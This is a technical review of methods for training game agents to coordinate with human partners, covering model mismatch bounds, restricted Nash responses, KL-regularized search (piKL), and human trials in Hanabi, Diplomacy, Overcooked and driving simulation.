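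A result known as the *simulation lemma* limits how far off a predicted score can be. Let ε(s) be half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the person's in situation s. In a game of T steps with at most one point per step,

|J(π, π_H) − J(π, π̂_H)| ≤ T² × ε̄(π)

where ε̄(π) is the average of ε(s) over the situations that π and the real person reach together. The square arises for the same reason as in the εT² bound for cloning. The A/B/C game has one step worth up to 10 points, and the 60 per cent model has an ε of 0.3, so the limit is 3 points. Playing A reaches this limit exactly, since the model predicts 6 and the agent earns 3.

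The developer can't measure ε̄(π_B) before anyone has played with π_B, but can measure the average error on recorded games between people. *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) connects the two with a mismatch factor, c(π). To compute it, divide how often each situation-action pair occurs under π by how often it occurs in the data, and take the largest ratio. The average error in play with π can be up to c(π) times the error on the recorded games.

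The partner model's average error can be much larger in the situations the agent creates than in the recorded data. Suppose the model is completely wrong about what people do when someone blocks a corridor, and right about everything else. If blocked corridors make up one in a thousand recorded steps, the average recorded error is 0.1 per cent. An agent that has learned to block the corridor half the time faces an average error of 50 per cent, 500 times as large. If the record contains no blocked corridors, this ratio has no upper limit.

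Ross and Bagnell prove a bound of this kind for learned models of any system, and give examples that reach it. They also expect the bad case to be common in practice. A model fitted to little data from some region may overestimate how good that region is, and the agent then has a reason to go there. In their example, a developer fits a model of a helicopter to flights close to the desired path, and the controller trained on that model steers the helicopter into conditions the model predicts poorly. The planner that got stuck in loops with the human proxy in Carroll and colleagues' kitchens had a similar problem.

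### Scarce data from many kitchens

Yang and colleagues tested best responses to poor human models in *Overcooked*. Their agents had to work in unfamiliar kitchens, drawn from about ten trillion possible layouts. A program simulated the humans by planning a sensible route to its next task and following it, but waiting with a probability of 0.5 at each step, a figure the researchers fitted to real players.

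They paired this simulated human with itself for one 400-step game in each of 40 kitchens, which gave 32,000 examples, counting both cooks. They trained one clone on these data from scratch and others starting from a self-play agent's network. Unlike Carroll and colleagues' clones, these received the full state of the kitchen. The five test kitchens ranged from the easiest to the hardest, judged by the best score self-play could reach.

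The clone trained from scratch delivered no soup in any of the five kitchens when paired with a copy of itself. The clones that started from near-optimal play scored much closer to the simulated human. But the prediction losses were almost the same, at 1.60 for the clone trained from scratch, 1.70 for the one that started from near-optimal play, and 1.61 for a version that retrained only the network's last layer.

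This is mostly because the simulated human waited in about 55 per cent of all steps, and the plain clone kept its loss low by overpredicting waiting. A policy that gave waiting a probability of 55 per cent and each of the other five actions 9 per cent, whatever the state of the kitchen, would have a loss of about 1.41 in natural logarithms. If Yang and colleagues used the same units, that is lower than the loss of any of the three clones in the test kitchens.

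The researchers then trained a best response to each human model and paired it with the simulated human. The agent trained with the plain clone did worse than the self-play agent. All the best-response agents had started from the self-play network, so further training with this clone had evidently made the agent a worse partner. The best responses to the improved clones scored highest in almost every kitchen, though sometimes by slim margins.

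The design probably favoured the near-optimal starting point. The simulated human's main weakness was slowness, so its task choices were close to those of a self-play agent. Yang and colleagues report similar preliminary results with two other simulated humans, one of which also made more varied errors. They did not test the agents with people, who may have habits that a near-optimal starting point makes harder to learn.

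A clone that plays terribly can still be a useful training partner. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) released small sets of human Hanabi games, 1,858 with two players and 1,221 with three, and trained several agents on them. They tested the agents with human proxies, which they had made by cloning a much larger collection of games and then improving the clones with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from human play. The last column of the table shows how badly each two-player agent predicted human moves.

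| Agent | Two players | Three players | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of the small dataset | 2.12 | 3.31 | 0.86 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 6.34 | 12.60 |
| Best response to a clone of the small dataset | 19.41 | 11.89 | 10.82 |
| Best response to a clone of the full dataset | 22.59 | 18.80 | 5.00 |

The clone had the lowest prediction loss of these agents but by far the lowest scores, with a median of zero. Yet the best response to a clone trained on the same small dataset scored 19.41 with two players, possibly because the clone used hints much as people do and failed mainly in unfamiliar positions, which a best response can learn to avoid. In Yang and colleagues' kitchens, the plain clone could not finish the basic task, so an agent could learn little from it about working with a competent partner.

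More data still helped, by about 3 points with two players and 7 with three. The last row may overstate the method's performance, because the proxies began as clones of the same full dataset. An agent trained with off-belief learning and no human data scored 21.04 with two players, more than the best response to the small-data clone.

### Trusting the model only partly

Poker researchers met the same problem with opponents. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, studied two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. They observed seven poker programs, usually for 5 million hands each, as each played an opponent that called and raised at random. They modelled each program by counting how often it folded, called or raised in each type of situation, then computed a best response in a simplified version of the game. The random opponent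 spread the observations over many situations, which in Ross and Bagnell's terms keeps the mismatch factor low. Watching a program play itself required considerably more hands.

Winnings in the table are in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player who always folds loses 750. The averages cover all seven programs and an eighth that approximates a *Nash equilibrium*. This is a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In two-player poker, an equilibrium strategy has the same kind of guarantee as a minimax move.

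| Modelled opponent | Best response against it | Best response, average | Restricted response against it | Restricted response, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 |

The best responses did well against the opponents they were built for and badly against most others. The equilibrium program beat A60, a weak program, by 93, but every best response built for a different opponent lost to A60. Even a small change in the opponent reduced winnings. S1399 and S1239 differ only in how long the same algorithm ran, yet the best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106.

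The *restricted Nash response* in the last two columns hedges against such changes. It solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play freely. With u(σ, τ) for the agent's expected winnings when it plays σ against τ, and τ_M for the model, the agent chooses the σ that maximises

p × u(σ, τ_M) + (1 − p) × [min over τ of u(σ, τ)]

When p is 1, this is an ordinary best response, and when p is 0, it is an equilibrium strategy. Values in between balance exploiting the modelled opponent against limiting the strategy's own *exploitability*, which is how much a perfect opponent could win against it beyond the value of the game. Johanson and colleagues prove that each restricted response is the best reply to the model among all strategies that are no more exploitable than it is. For the table, they chose p so that exploitability was about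 100.

The first steps away from a full best response often give up little profit and remove a lot of risk. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, measured this in Leduc hold'em, a much smaller poker game. Against one opponent far from equilibrium, a p of 0.5 kept 46 per cent of the best response's gain with only 6 per cent of its exploitability. Flipping a coin between the equilibrium strategy and the full best response is a poor substitute, because it keeps half of the best response's exploitability.

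Li and Huang add a check that does not depend on the model. Before the agent uses a new strategy, it calculates the most that a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards the strategy if this exceeds a set limit. A wrong model can make the agent miss out on winnings but cannot push its expected losses past the limit. The method stayed within the limit in all 36,000 hands that the researchers audited. The check works only in games small enough for the agent to calculate the worst case exactly.

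In the A/B/C game, an agent could similarly assume that the person follows the 60 per cent model with probability p and otherwise makes the worst choice for the team. A is then worth 6p and C is still worth 5, so the agent plays C unless p is above five-sixths. Playing C protects the agent if the model is wrong, but scores one point less on average if the model is right. This approach works badly in many team games. In the Forced Coordination kitchen, the worst partner reduces every policy's score to zero by refusing to help. The second term of the formula is then the same for all policies, so the agent plays its ordinary best response.

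### People who respond to the agent

A model can predict recorded play perfectly and still be wrong about how people will react to a new partner. *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a human and an AI who need both a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire. The hydrant is the closest tool to the human, so an agent that treats the human's choice as fixed takes the long route to the extinguisher. But if the human watches where the agent is going, the agent can head for the hydrant and leave the extinguisher to the human, which is faster.

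Yu and colleagues built a game around this idea. Two players move at the same time on an eight-by-eight grid, and each can reach one star and one triangle. They score if both reach the same shape, and get nothing if they choose different shapes or collide. They can't talk, so each has to guess the other's goal from its movements.

The researchers first cloned the movements of 190 online workers who had been told which goal to reach. On new players, the clone predicted 79 per cent of moves correctly, compared with 45 per cent for a model that always took the shortest path. They then modelled how a person guesses the agent's goal g, using Bayes' rule:

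P(g | moves so far) ∝ P(g) × Π π̂_H(move | situation, g)

The product runs over the agent's moves so far. The formula assumes that people expect the agent to move as another person would. Suppose the star and the triangle are equally likely at first, and a person heading for the star would move up 60 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a person heading for the triangle. The observer gives the star a probability of 75 per cent after one upward move and 90 per cent after two. The simulated partner then chooses its own goal based on this belief, so an agent training with it can learn to make its intentions clear.

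The researchers tested three of their agents with three simulated partners in 10,000 random layouts. The figures are average scores.

| Simulated partner | Self-play agent | Agent trained with the clone | Agent trained with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play agent | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Clone | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Clone that infers the agent's goal | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief-trained agent did best with a partner that watched it, but it did worse than the clone-trained agent when the partner did not watch. Modelling a partner's adaptation is therefore also risky if people pay little attention.

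In the trial with real partners, each of 400 workers played 30 games with one of five types of agent. The belief-trained agent scored significantly higher than all the others, including the clone-trained agent (p < .0001), which beat the self-play agent. In one layout, the belief-trained agent moved up, signalling that it was heading for the star, and 10 of its 12 human partners went there too. The self-play agent moved down, which didn't make its goal clear, and only 5 of its 13 partners chose the same shape as it did.

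People may not have inferred the agents' goals very accurately. In a separate test, participants watched four to eight moves by agents that had not been rewarded for making their goals clear, and identified the goal only 55 to 60 per cent of the time. They did better with agents that had been rewarded for this, so some of the benefit probably comes from clearer movement. The belief model also updates beliefs by a fixed rule. It allows for a person who changes their mind during a game, but not for one who learns over many games how a particular agent behaves. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

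Copying has this problem too. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (2024) considers a coordinator who recommends actions to a group, as a navigation service might recommend routes to drivers. A learner that copies the coordinator can achieve the same total score for the group and still leave members with an arbitrarily large incentive to ignore its advice. Whether a member benefits from ignoring the advice depends on what the learner would recommend afterwards. If everyone in the record followed the advice, the learner has no examples of what the coordinator would recommend after someone ignored it.

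### Collecting new games with the agent

If the model is wrong about situations that the agent creates, the obvious remedy is to record people in those situations. Ross and Bagnell turn this idea into a procedure that resembles DAgger but corrects the model instead of the policy. The developer trains an agent with the current model, runs it in the real system, adds the results to the data and refits the model. In each round, half of the new data comes from the current agent and half from a separate source, such as expert demonstrations, that covers the situations a good policy would reach. The mismatch factor for the learned policy, c(π_B), then disappears from the guarantee, but the factor for the policy it is compared with remains, so the separate source must still cover the situations that policy reaches. In their experiments on simulated helicopter aerobatics, this procedure worked better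 than fitting the model once.

For a partner model, the old games between people could be the separate source, and games with the agent would supply the rest of the data. Suppose the mistaken estimate of 60 per cent in the A/B/C game came from 100 recorded rounds. The agent plays A, and the developer records the person's replies, about 30 per cent of which are A. If the developer pools all the rounds, the estimate falls below 50 per cent after a little over 50 new ones, and the agent switches to C. If the developer instead gives the old and new data equal weight, the estimate falls to about 45 per cent as soon as there are enough new rounds to be reliable.

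The guarantee assumes that the system stays the same while the developer collects data. If people adapt to each new agent, some of the earlier records will describe habits they have since dropped. The size of this problem probably varies. Yu and colleagues trained separate clones on games with different AI teammates, then tested each clone on games with the other teammates. Accuracy stayed between 75 and 79 per cent, which suggests that changing the teammate had little effect on how people moved. But those participants had been told their goals. When later participants chose their own, the clone predicted 61 per cent of moves when given a random goal and 73 per cent when it used the belief model to infer one.

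Direct tests of refitting with human partners seem to be rare. Two recent studies tried agents that adjust to a partner during play, which needs no new training. *CooT* (2025) describes an agent that takes its earlier games with the current partner as input. In a trial with 36 people in the Coordination Ring kitchen, participants rated it higher for collaboration and adaptivity than three other agents, one of them a clone, and half chose it as their favourite partner. The agent in *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) switches between learned skills according to what its partner does. With real people, it scored 22 to 47 per cent more than another agent, HiPT. Neither result shows what refitting would add. Measuring that would require a trial of two agents that differ only in whether their partner model has learned from people's games with an earlier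 version of the agent.

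## Improving on human play while staying close to it

A clone keeps people's mistakes, and a best response to a faulty model can do worse than the clone. A developer can also start from the clone's probabilities and let the agent depart from them only where it expects to gain enough. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method of this kind called piKL. It begins with an *anchor policy*, π_anc, which is usually a clone. The agent then chooses each action with probability

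P(a | s) ∝ π_anc(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the agent expects after action a, and λ is a positive number that the developer sets. For a single decision, this policy maximises

Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a) − λ × KL(π ‖ π_anc)

The sum is the expected reward. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the anchor, and a larger λ penalises that movement more. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the short proof for language models, which developers often train with the same penalty. Setting the derivative for each action to zero gives log π = log π_anc + Q/λ plus a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula.

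The effect of λ is easiest to see in the odds between two actions:

P(a) / P(b) = [π_anc(a) / π_anc(b)] × exp([Q(a) − Q(b)] / λ)

If one action is worth λ points more than another, the agent's odds of choosing it over the other are e (about 2.7) times the anchor's. When λ is very large, the agent imitates the anchor. As λ approaches zero, it plays the best response among the actions that the anchor sometimes takes.

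In the A/B/C game, B is worth 1.2 points more than A with the real person. With λ at 1, the odds of B over A rise from 7:3 to almost 8:1. The table shows the average score with the real person when the anchor and the partner model are the same clone.

| λ | Correct model (A 30%) | Wrong model (A 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (sampling clone) | 3.84 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 3.90 | 3.29 |
| 1 | 4.06 | 3.02 |
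| Close to 0 | 4.20 | 3.00 |
| Best response with no anchor | 5.00 | 3.00 |

With the correct model, lowering λ raises the score, but never above 4.2, because the anchor assigns zero probability to the safe action C. If the anchor assigned C even 1 per cent, an agent with λ = 0.1 would play C about 98 per cent of the time.

With the wrong model, the anchor reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. A cruder compromise would beat a λ of 5 in both columns here. An agent that copied the clone in four rounds out of five, and always played the clone's better-looking action in the fifth, would average 3.91 with the correct model and 3.38 with the wrong one.

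The example is unfavourable to piKL because the model's error is so large. The model's estimate for A is 3.6 points higher than for B, when A is really worth 1.2 points less. piKL suits games where errors in Q are small and blunders lose many points. With λ at 1, it makes a 5-point blunder about 150 times less likely relative to the right move, while an error of 0.1 points in Q changes the odds by only about 10 per cent.

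### Chess clones that play below their players

Clones of strong chess players make such blunders, which the players themselves rarely make. Maia, the weak partner in Hamade and colleagues' team games, is one of a family of clones from *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) designed to match human moves at a chosen skill level. Jacob and colleagues used three versions, each trained on roughly 10 million Lichess games by players within 100 rating points of each other.

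At low temperatures, the weakest Maia models seem to outplay the people they copy, as Zhang and colleagues' two weakest models did. The strongest Maia model, trained on players rated 1,900 to 1,999, is rated hundreds of points below those players except in the fastest games. This is probably because strong players look several moves ahead, which a clone that picks moves without any search can't do.

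Jacob and colleagues therefore added Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on moves that look promising or to which the clone assigns a high probability. A constant called c_puct sets how heavily the search weights the clone's probabilities. Earlier research had shown that this kind of search approximately maximises reward minus a KL penalty, so c_puct acts much like λ. In Go, the anchor was a clone trained on about 73,000 games by professional players.

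The table shows how often the program's top-ranked move matched the human's, and how often the program beat the clone without search. The chess figures are for the strongest Maia.

| c_puct | Chess: moves predicted | Chess: games won | Go: moves predicted | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
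| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c_puct to 2 makes the program both stronger and more human-like. This makes sense if the search is mostly removing mistakes that the clone introduced. Below 2, the program keeps getting stronger but predicts people less well, which suggests that the search has begun to remove mistakes people do make.

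The pattern across players fits the idea that the search restores human planning. For players rated about 1,900, search improved prediction by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by 2.2 in the slowest games. For players rated about 1,100, the improvement was at most 0.2 points. Avoiding random slips does not fully explain the wins, since the program with a c_puct of 2 still won 86 per cent of chess games when both sides played at a temperature of 0.3. Jacob and colleagues did not test these programs against people.

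### Predicting six other players

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone writes orders in secret and reveals them together. Players can support each other's units, and nobody is likely to win without help. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk, so they signal through their moves. If nobody wins outright, each player's score is the square of their number of centres, divided by the sum of all the players' squares. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3 per cent.

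The value of an order depends on what six other people are about to do, so Q is not known in advance. On each turn, Jacob and colleagues' program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from a clone of human play. It then simulates hundreds of rounds in which every player chooses by the piKL formula, using average results against the others' choices so far as Q. The program plays its average policy over all the rounds.

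The researchers placed one such agent in games with six copies of the clone.

| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0 (no anchor) | 46.5% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the clone and played considerably better. The best score came at 0.001, so a weak anchor made the agent stronger than no anchor. This is possible because the same λ applies to the agent's own play and to its predictions of the other players. At zero, the agent models all seven players as reasoning strategically from the values alone, but the other six are clones, so its predictions of them are poor.

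### Three steps in Hanabi

The anchor makes an even bigger difference in Hanabi, where players must interpret hints as their partner meant them. The greedy clone averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. When Jacob and colleagues had it sample its moves instead, the average fell to 8.81, well below the human pairs' 15.88. A perfect copy of human play would not lose that many points through individual errors, although the clone also lost any understanding shared by particular pairs of players.

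They then added search to both players, with greedy choice throughout.

| λ | Human moves predicted | Score of two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Clone, no search | 63.6% | 19.72 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 22.93 |
| 1 | 60.2% | 23.39 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.72 |
| 0 | 25.3% | 19.98 |

With no anchor, the score falls back almost to the clone's, because each player's search assumes that its partner is the clone when the partner is another search program. The anchor keeps both players close enough to the clone for that assumption to be roughly true.

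Hu and colleagues built an agent for human partners in three steps, each with its own λ.

1. **Improve the partner model.** They generated 250,000 games in which each player used piKL with a λ drawn from a range centred on 1, 2, 5 or 10. They trained a new network on these games and gave it the approximate λ as an input, so that one model could play at several skill levels. With a copy of itself, it averaged 21.81 points at a λ of 10 and 22.66 at a λ of 1.
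2. **Train a regularised best response.** Reinforcement learning trained an agent with this partner model. When comparing actions, the agent added λ log π_anc(a) to each estimated value, with λ set to 0.1 and the original clone as the anchor.
3. **Search during play.** Before each move, the agent simulated about 5,000 continuations. Here the anchor was the best response from the previous step, and λ was 2.

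The small λ in the second step mainly affects choices between actions of similar value. An action to which the clone gives a probability of 1 per cent must be worth about 0.4 points more than one it gives 50 per cent. This discourages the agent from exploiting errors in the partner model. The third step addresses positions unlike those in training, where the network's choice could be very bad. Its larger λ means the search replaces the network's choice only when the difference in value is substantial.

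The method was expensive. Generating the games for the first step took 500 graphics processors 42 hours.

### The Hanabi trials with people

For comparison, Hu and colleagues trained a best response to the original clone with no anchor. It averaged 23.19 points with the clone. They then recruited 56 testers of varying skill and paired each with this agent, the regularised agent and a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Testers met the partners in random order under anonymous usernames, and the agents paused before moving so that testers could not identify them by their speed.

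| Testers | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the regularised agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

These results don't show which of the two agents is better. Their overall averages differ by 0.45 points, and each average has a standard error of about 1.3. Over 56 games, that is a lead of 25 points, of which 20 came from the two newcomers. The plain best response had slightly higher averages with beginners and intermediate players.

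The regularised agent's lead over human experts is larger, at 2.6 points, but the standard error is nearly 2 points if the two averages are treated as independent. Comparing partners within each tester might be more precise, since the same people played with every partner. Expert testers did best with other experts, who tend to share well-known conventions and mostly play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data.

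The plain best response scored 23.19 with the clone but 16.73 with people. The regularised agent's score fell by a similar amount, from about 23 with its own partner model to 17.18 with people. Much of the fall probably reflects how hard it is to play with strangers, many of them beginners, so the plain best response's drop does not prove that it had overfitted.

Hu and colleagues expected the regularised agent to do better with strong players, so they ran another trial with experts only. Each expert alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games, knew which agent was playing, and earned 60 cents a point.

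| | Plain best response | Regularised agent | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 111 | 113 | |
| Average score | 21.21 | 22.23 | 0.097 |
| Perfect games (25 points) | 22.5% | 31.9% | 0.058 |

The evidence modestly favours the regularised agent, which was ahead on both measures, though neither difference was significant at the usual 0.05 level. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give about 0.19 and 0.11, based on the reported standard errors. Each expert contributed several games, and if the tests ignored this, the true uncertainty is greater still.

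The budget did not cover testing the three steps separately, so even a clear win would not have shown which of them helped. No tester played with the plain clone either, so the trials compare two ways of planning around people but don't show how much either gains over copying them. Carroll and colleagues' trials in the kitchen game also lacked a comparison with copying.

### A Diplomacy tournament

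The Diplomacy results above suggest using one λ to predict people's moves and a smaller one to choose the agent's own. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) did this with an agent called Diplodocus.

The main methods correspond to extreme values of the two settings. If λ is very large for everyone, the agent is a clone. If it is very large for the other players and zero for the agent, the agent plays a best response to the clone. If it is zero for everyone, the program looks for an equilibrium, as self-play does. Diplodocus models each player's λ as coming from a range of values, so its predictions mix human-like and stronger play. It chooses its own moves with a λ near the bottom of the range.

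Unlike the earlier agent, Diplodocus also learned from self-play, with every player using the regularised search. Two comparison agents show why the penalty for leaving human play has to stay in place during training. DORA started from random play and DNVI from a clone, but neither had the penalty, and both became worse at predicting people as training went on. Diplodocus-High, which kept the penalty, improved its score while still predicting people well.

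The tournament consisted of 200 games, each with one agent and six people who did not know which player was the agent. Sixty-two people took part, from beginners to experts, and each agent played 50 games. The ratings in the last column also adjust for the strength of the opponents and the starting country.

| Agent | Score in games among programs | Score with people | Rank by rating, out of 43 |
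|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| Best response to the clone | 18% | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA (self-play) | 13% | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

Both versions of Diplodocus scored nearly twice an equal share. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the error margins are too wide to show that either version beats the best humans, or to distinguish either version clearly from the best response. In games among programs, which they could run in much larger numbers, Diplodocus led the best response by about ten percentage points, with standard errors of one point. Most programs in that pool also used human clones and search, which favoured Diplodocus. Again, no plain clone played in the tournament.

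Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the advantage to a more accurate model of the opponents. A best response to a clone is trained against opponents that blunder as often as the clone does, so it misjudges positions that both sides must play accurately. Three expert players reviewed anonymised games, and their comments partly fit this account. Two thought that the best response issued support orders that made little sense, and the third said that it signalled friendship to everybody at once, which made the signal uninformative. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. One called Diplodocus-Low exceptional, and another called it very weak.

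### Half an hour of driving

The Hanabi clone needed hundreds of thousands of games. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tested how little data an anchor needs. Its agents learned to drive in simulation, earning a point for reaching a destination and losing one for colliding or leaving the road. Agents trained by self-play alone sometimes squeezed through narrow gaps in traffic.

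The researchers trained clones on between 10 minutes and 30 hours of human driving and used each as an anchor during self-play. They then placed the agent in 10,000 new traffic scenes, where all other road users followed recorded human paths. The table compares the results with those of SMART, an imitation method that they fine-tuned in simulation.

| Method | Human driving data | Collisions at fault | Left the road |
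|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

Half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, and more data reduced them only slightly further. That was evidently enough to steer self-play towards habits compatible with human driving, even though an imitator trained on the same amount crashed often. Self-play ran for 20 billion simulated steps, equivalent to about 63 years of driving.

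However, the anchored agent left the road more often. With 30 minutes of data, the agent completed 96.8 per cent of scenes without colliding or leaving the road, compared with 96.7 per cent with no data. The recorded road users could not brake, swerve or hesitate in response to the agent, so the test measures whether it fits in with what people did, not how drivers would react to it.

### Staying close is not the same as working together

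Anchoring an agent to familiar behaviour may not be enough to help its partner. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested this with two language models, a stronger "senior" and a frozen "junior" that sometimes has to take over the senior's work. One version trained the senior alone, with a KL penalty for departing from the junior. At a weak setting of 0.001, the senior kept its ability, but handoffs went no better than after ordinary training. At 0.1, the senior's own results fell by more than five percentage points, and handoff accuracy was the lowest of the methods compared.

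The paper's own method has the two models write answers together and share the reward. The penalised senior was not trained this way, since it was rewarded only for answers it wrote alone. The junior was an earlier version of the model, not a person, but the result suggests that similarity to a partner is no substitute for training with one. Hu and colleagues' method adds the anchor to best-response training.

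### Choosing λ and deciding what to keep

The effect of a given λ depends on the scale of the rewards. Jacob and colleagues used values around 0.001 to 0.1 in Diplomacy, where a player's score lies between 0 and 1, and values around 0.5 to 10 or more in Hanabi, where a game is worth up to 25 points. If a developer multiplied every reward by ten, λ would also have to be ten times larger to produce the same agent.

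One way to choose λ is to lower it until the agent starts to predict held-out human games less well, which in the chess experiment happened below a c_puct of 2. This setting is reasonable for a partner model, but not necessarily for the agent itself, which should depart from human play where people make mistakes. To choose the agent's λ, the developer needs to measure how well the agent scores with partners it did not train with, ideally including people.

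Theory helps mainly in competitive games. Jacob and colleagues prove that in two-player zero-sum games, a perfect opponent can gain at most λ log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability the anchor gives any action. If λ is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the limit is about 0.014. There is no comparable guarantee that a human teammate will cope with the agent.

The odds formula also shows which human errors the agent keeps. In the kitchen example, the person fetches a plate nine times in ten, and copying that habit loses the agent 2 points. The table compares this habit with one that loses fewer points and with a rare mistake.

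| λ | Habit costing 2 points | Habit costing 0.2 points | Slip costing 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 90% | 90% | 2% |
| 2 | 77% | 89% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 55% | 88% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 86% | 0.04% |

Rare errors that lose a lot of reward disappear first, and common errors that lose little disappear last. Developers often want this, because many habits that lose little reward are really conventions, such as what a hint means or which direction people walk around a corridor. But the formula treats a harmless convention and a bad habit the same way if they lose the same amount of reward. The change is abrupt if the agent chooses greedily. In this example, a greedy agent always fetches the plate if λ is above 0.91 and never does if λ is below it.

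An anchor also preserves any error that Q does not penalise. In Jacob and colleagues' Diplomacy agent, the value network was also trained on human games. If people overrate a certain kind of position, the clone steers towards it and the value network overrates it too, so no choice of λ would correct the mistake. Self-play, which Bakhtin and colleagues used, can correct some of these errors because the values are then learned from the results of stronger play.

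The direction of the penalty matters as well. KL(π ‖ π_anc) becomes infinite if the agent takes an action that the anchor never takes, which is why the agent in the A/B/C game cannot learn to play C. Cornelisse and colleagues used the reverse, KL(π_anc ‖ π), as did Dizdarević and colleagues when they made their Hanabi proxies. This version allows new actions, but becomes infinite if the agent never takes an action that the anchor sometimes takes. With the correct model and λ at 0.5, the agent in the A/B/C game averages 4.16 points under the usual penalty. Under the reversed penalty, it plays C about 49 per cent of the time, B 44 per cent and A 7.5 per cent, and averages 4.5 points.

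Jacob and colleagues report that the direction was not critical in their games. The direction would matter more to a developer who suspects that the best way to help people is something people never do themselves.

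## Training with many simulated partners instead of a human model

A developer with no recordings, or too few to fit a reliable clone, can train the agent with a large pool of artificial partners, none of which represents a real person. Developers hope that an agent trained with very different partners will also cope with an unfamiliar person. Carroll and colleagues doubted that this kind of robustness explained their results, but they tested a population of only three agents.

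### Partners who have not finished learning

In Fictitious Co-Play, or FCP, Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 agents by self-play, each in a separate run. Separate runs tend to settle on different conventions, such as which side to pass on when two cooks meet. The researchers saved each agent before any training, when it reached half its final reward, and at the end, which gave them 96 partners of varying skill. They then trained a new agent to maximise its average score over this fixed pool:

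(1/96) Σ J(π, π_k)

Here π_k is the policy of partner k. The agent is not told which partner it has, so its network has a memory that lets the agent infer this during the game.

Repeated rounds of the A/B/C game show why the unfinished partners matter. Suppose the pool has five partners. One always plays A, one always plays B, and an untrained one plays each half the time. The other two are half-trained, and one plays A 75 per cent of the time while the other plays B 75 per cent of the time. The real person still plays A 30 per cent of the time, so after 20 rounds the agent might have seen six As and fourteen Bs. If it started by treating all five partners as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 82 per cent to the half-trained B player and 18 per cent to the untrained one. The predicted chance of A is 0.82 × 0.25 + 0.18 × 0.5, or about 30 per cent. The agent therefore plays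 C, the best response to this person, even though it was trained without human data.

If the pool contained only the two fully trained partners, the best policy after the first round would be to repeat the partner's last move. With the real person, this policy earns 0.3² × 10 + 0.7² × 6 = 3.84 points, the same as a sampling clone.

Strouse and colleagues ran a similar comparison in the kitchen game. The table shows average deliveries per 540-step game across five kitchens. The "varied networks" pools also included partners with networks of different sizes, some without memory.

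| Training pool | With a human proxy | With skilled programs | With untrained programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three stages (FCP) | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| All three stages, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained partners only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

Adding the unfinished partners more than doubled deliveries with the proxy, although nobody had designed their mistakes to look human. The experiment did not test the untrained and half-trained partners separately, so it is unclear which helped more.

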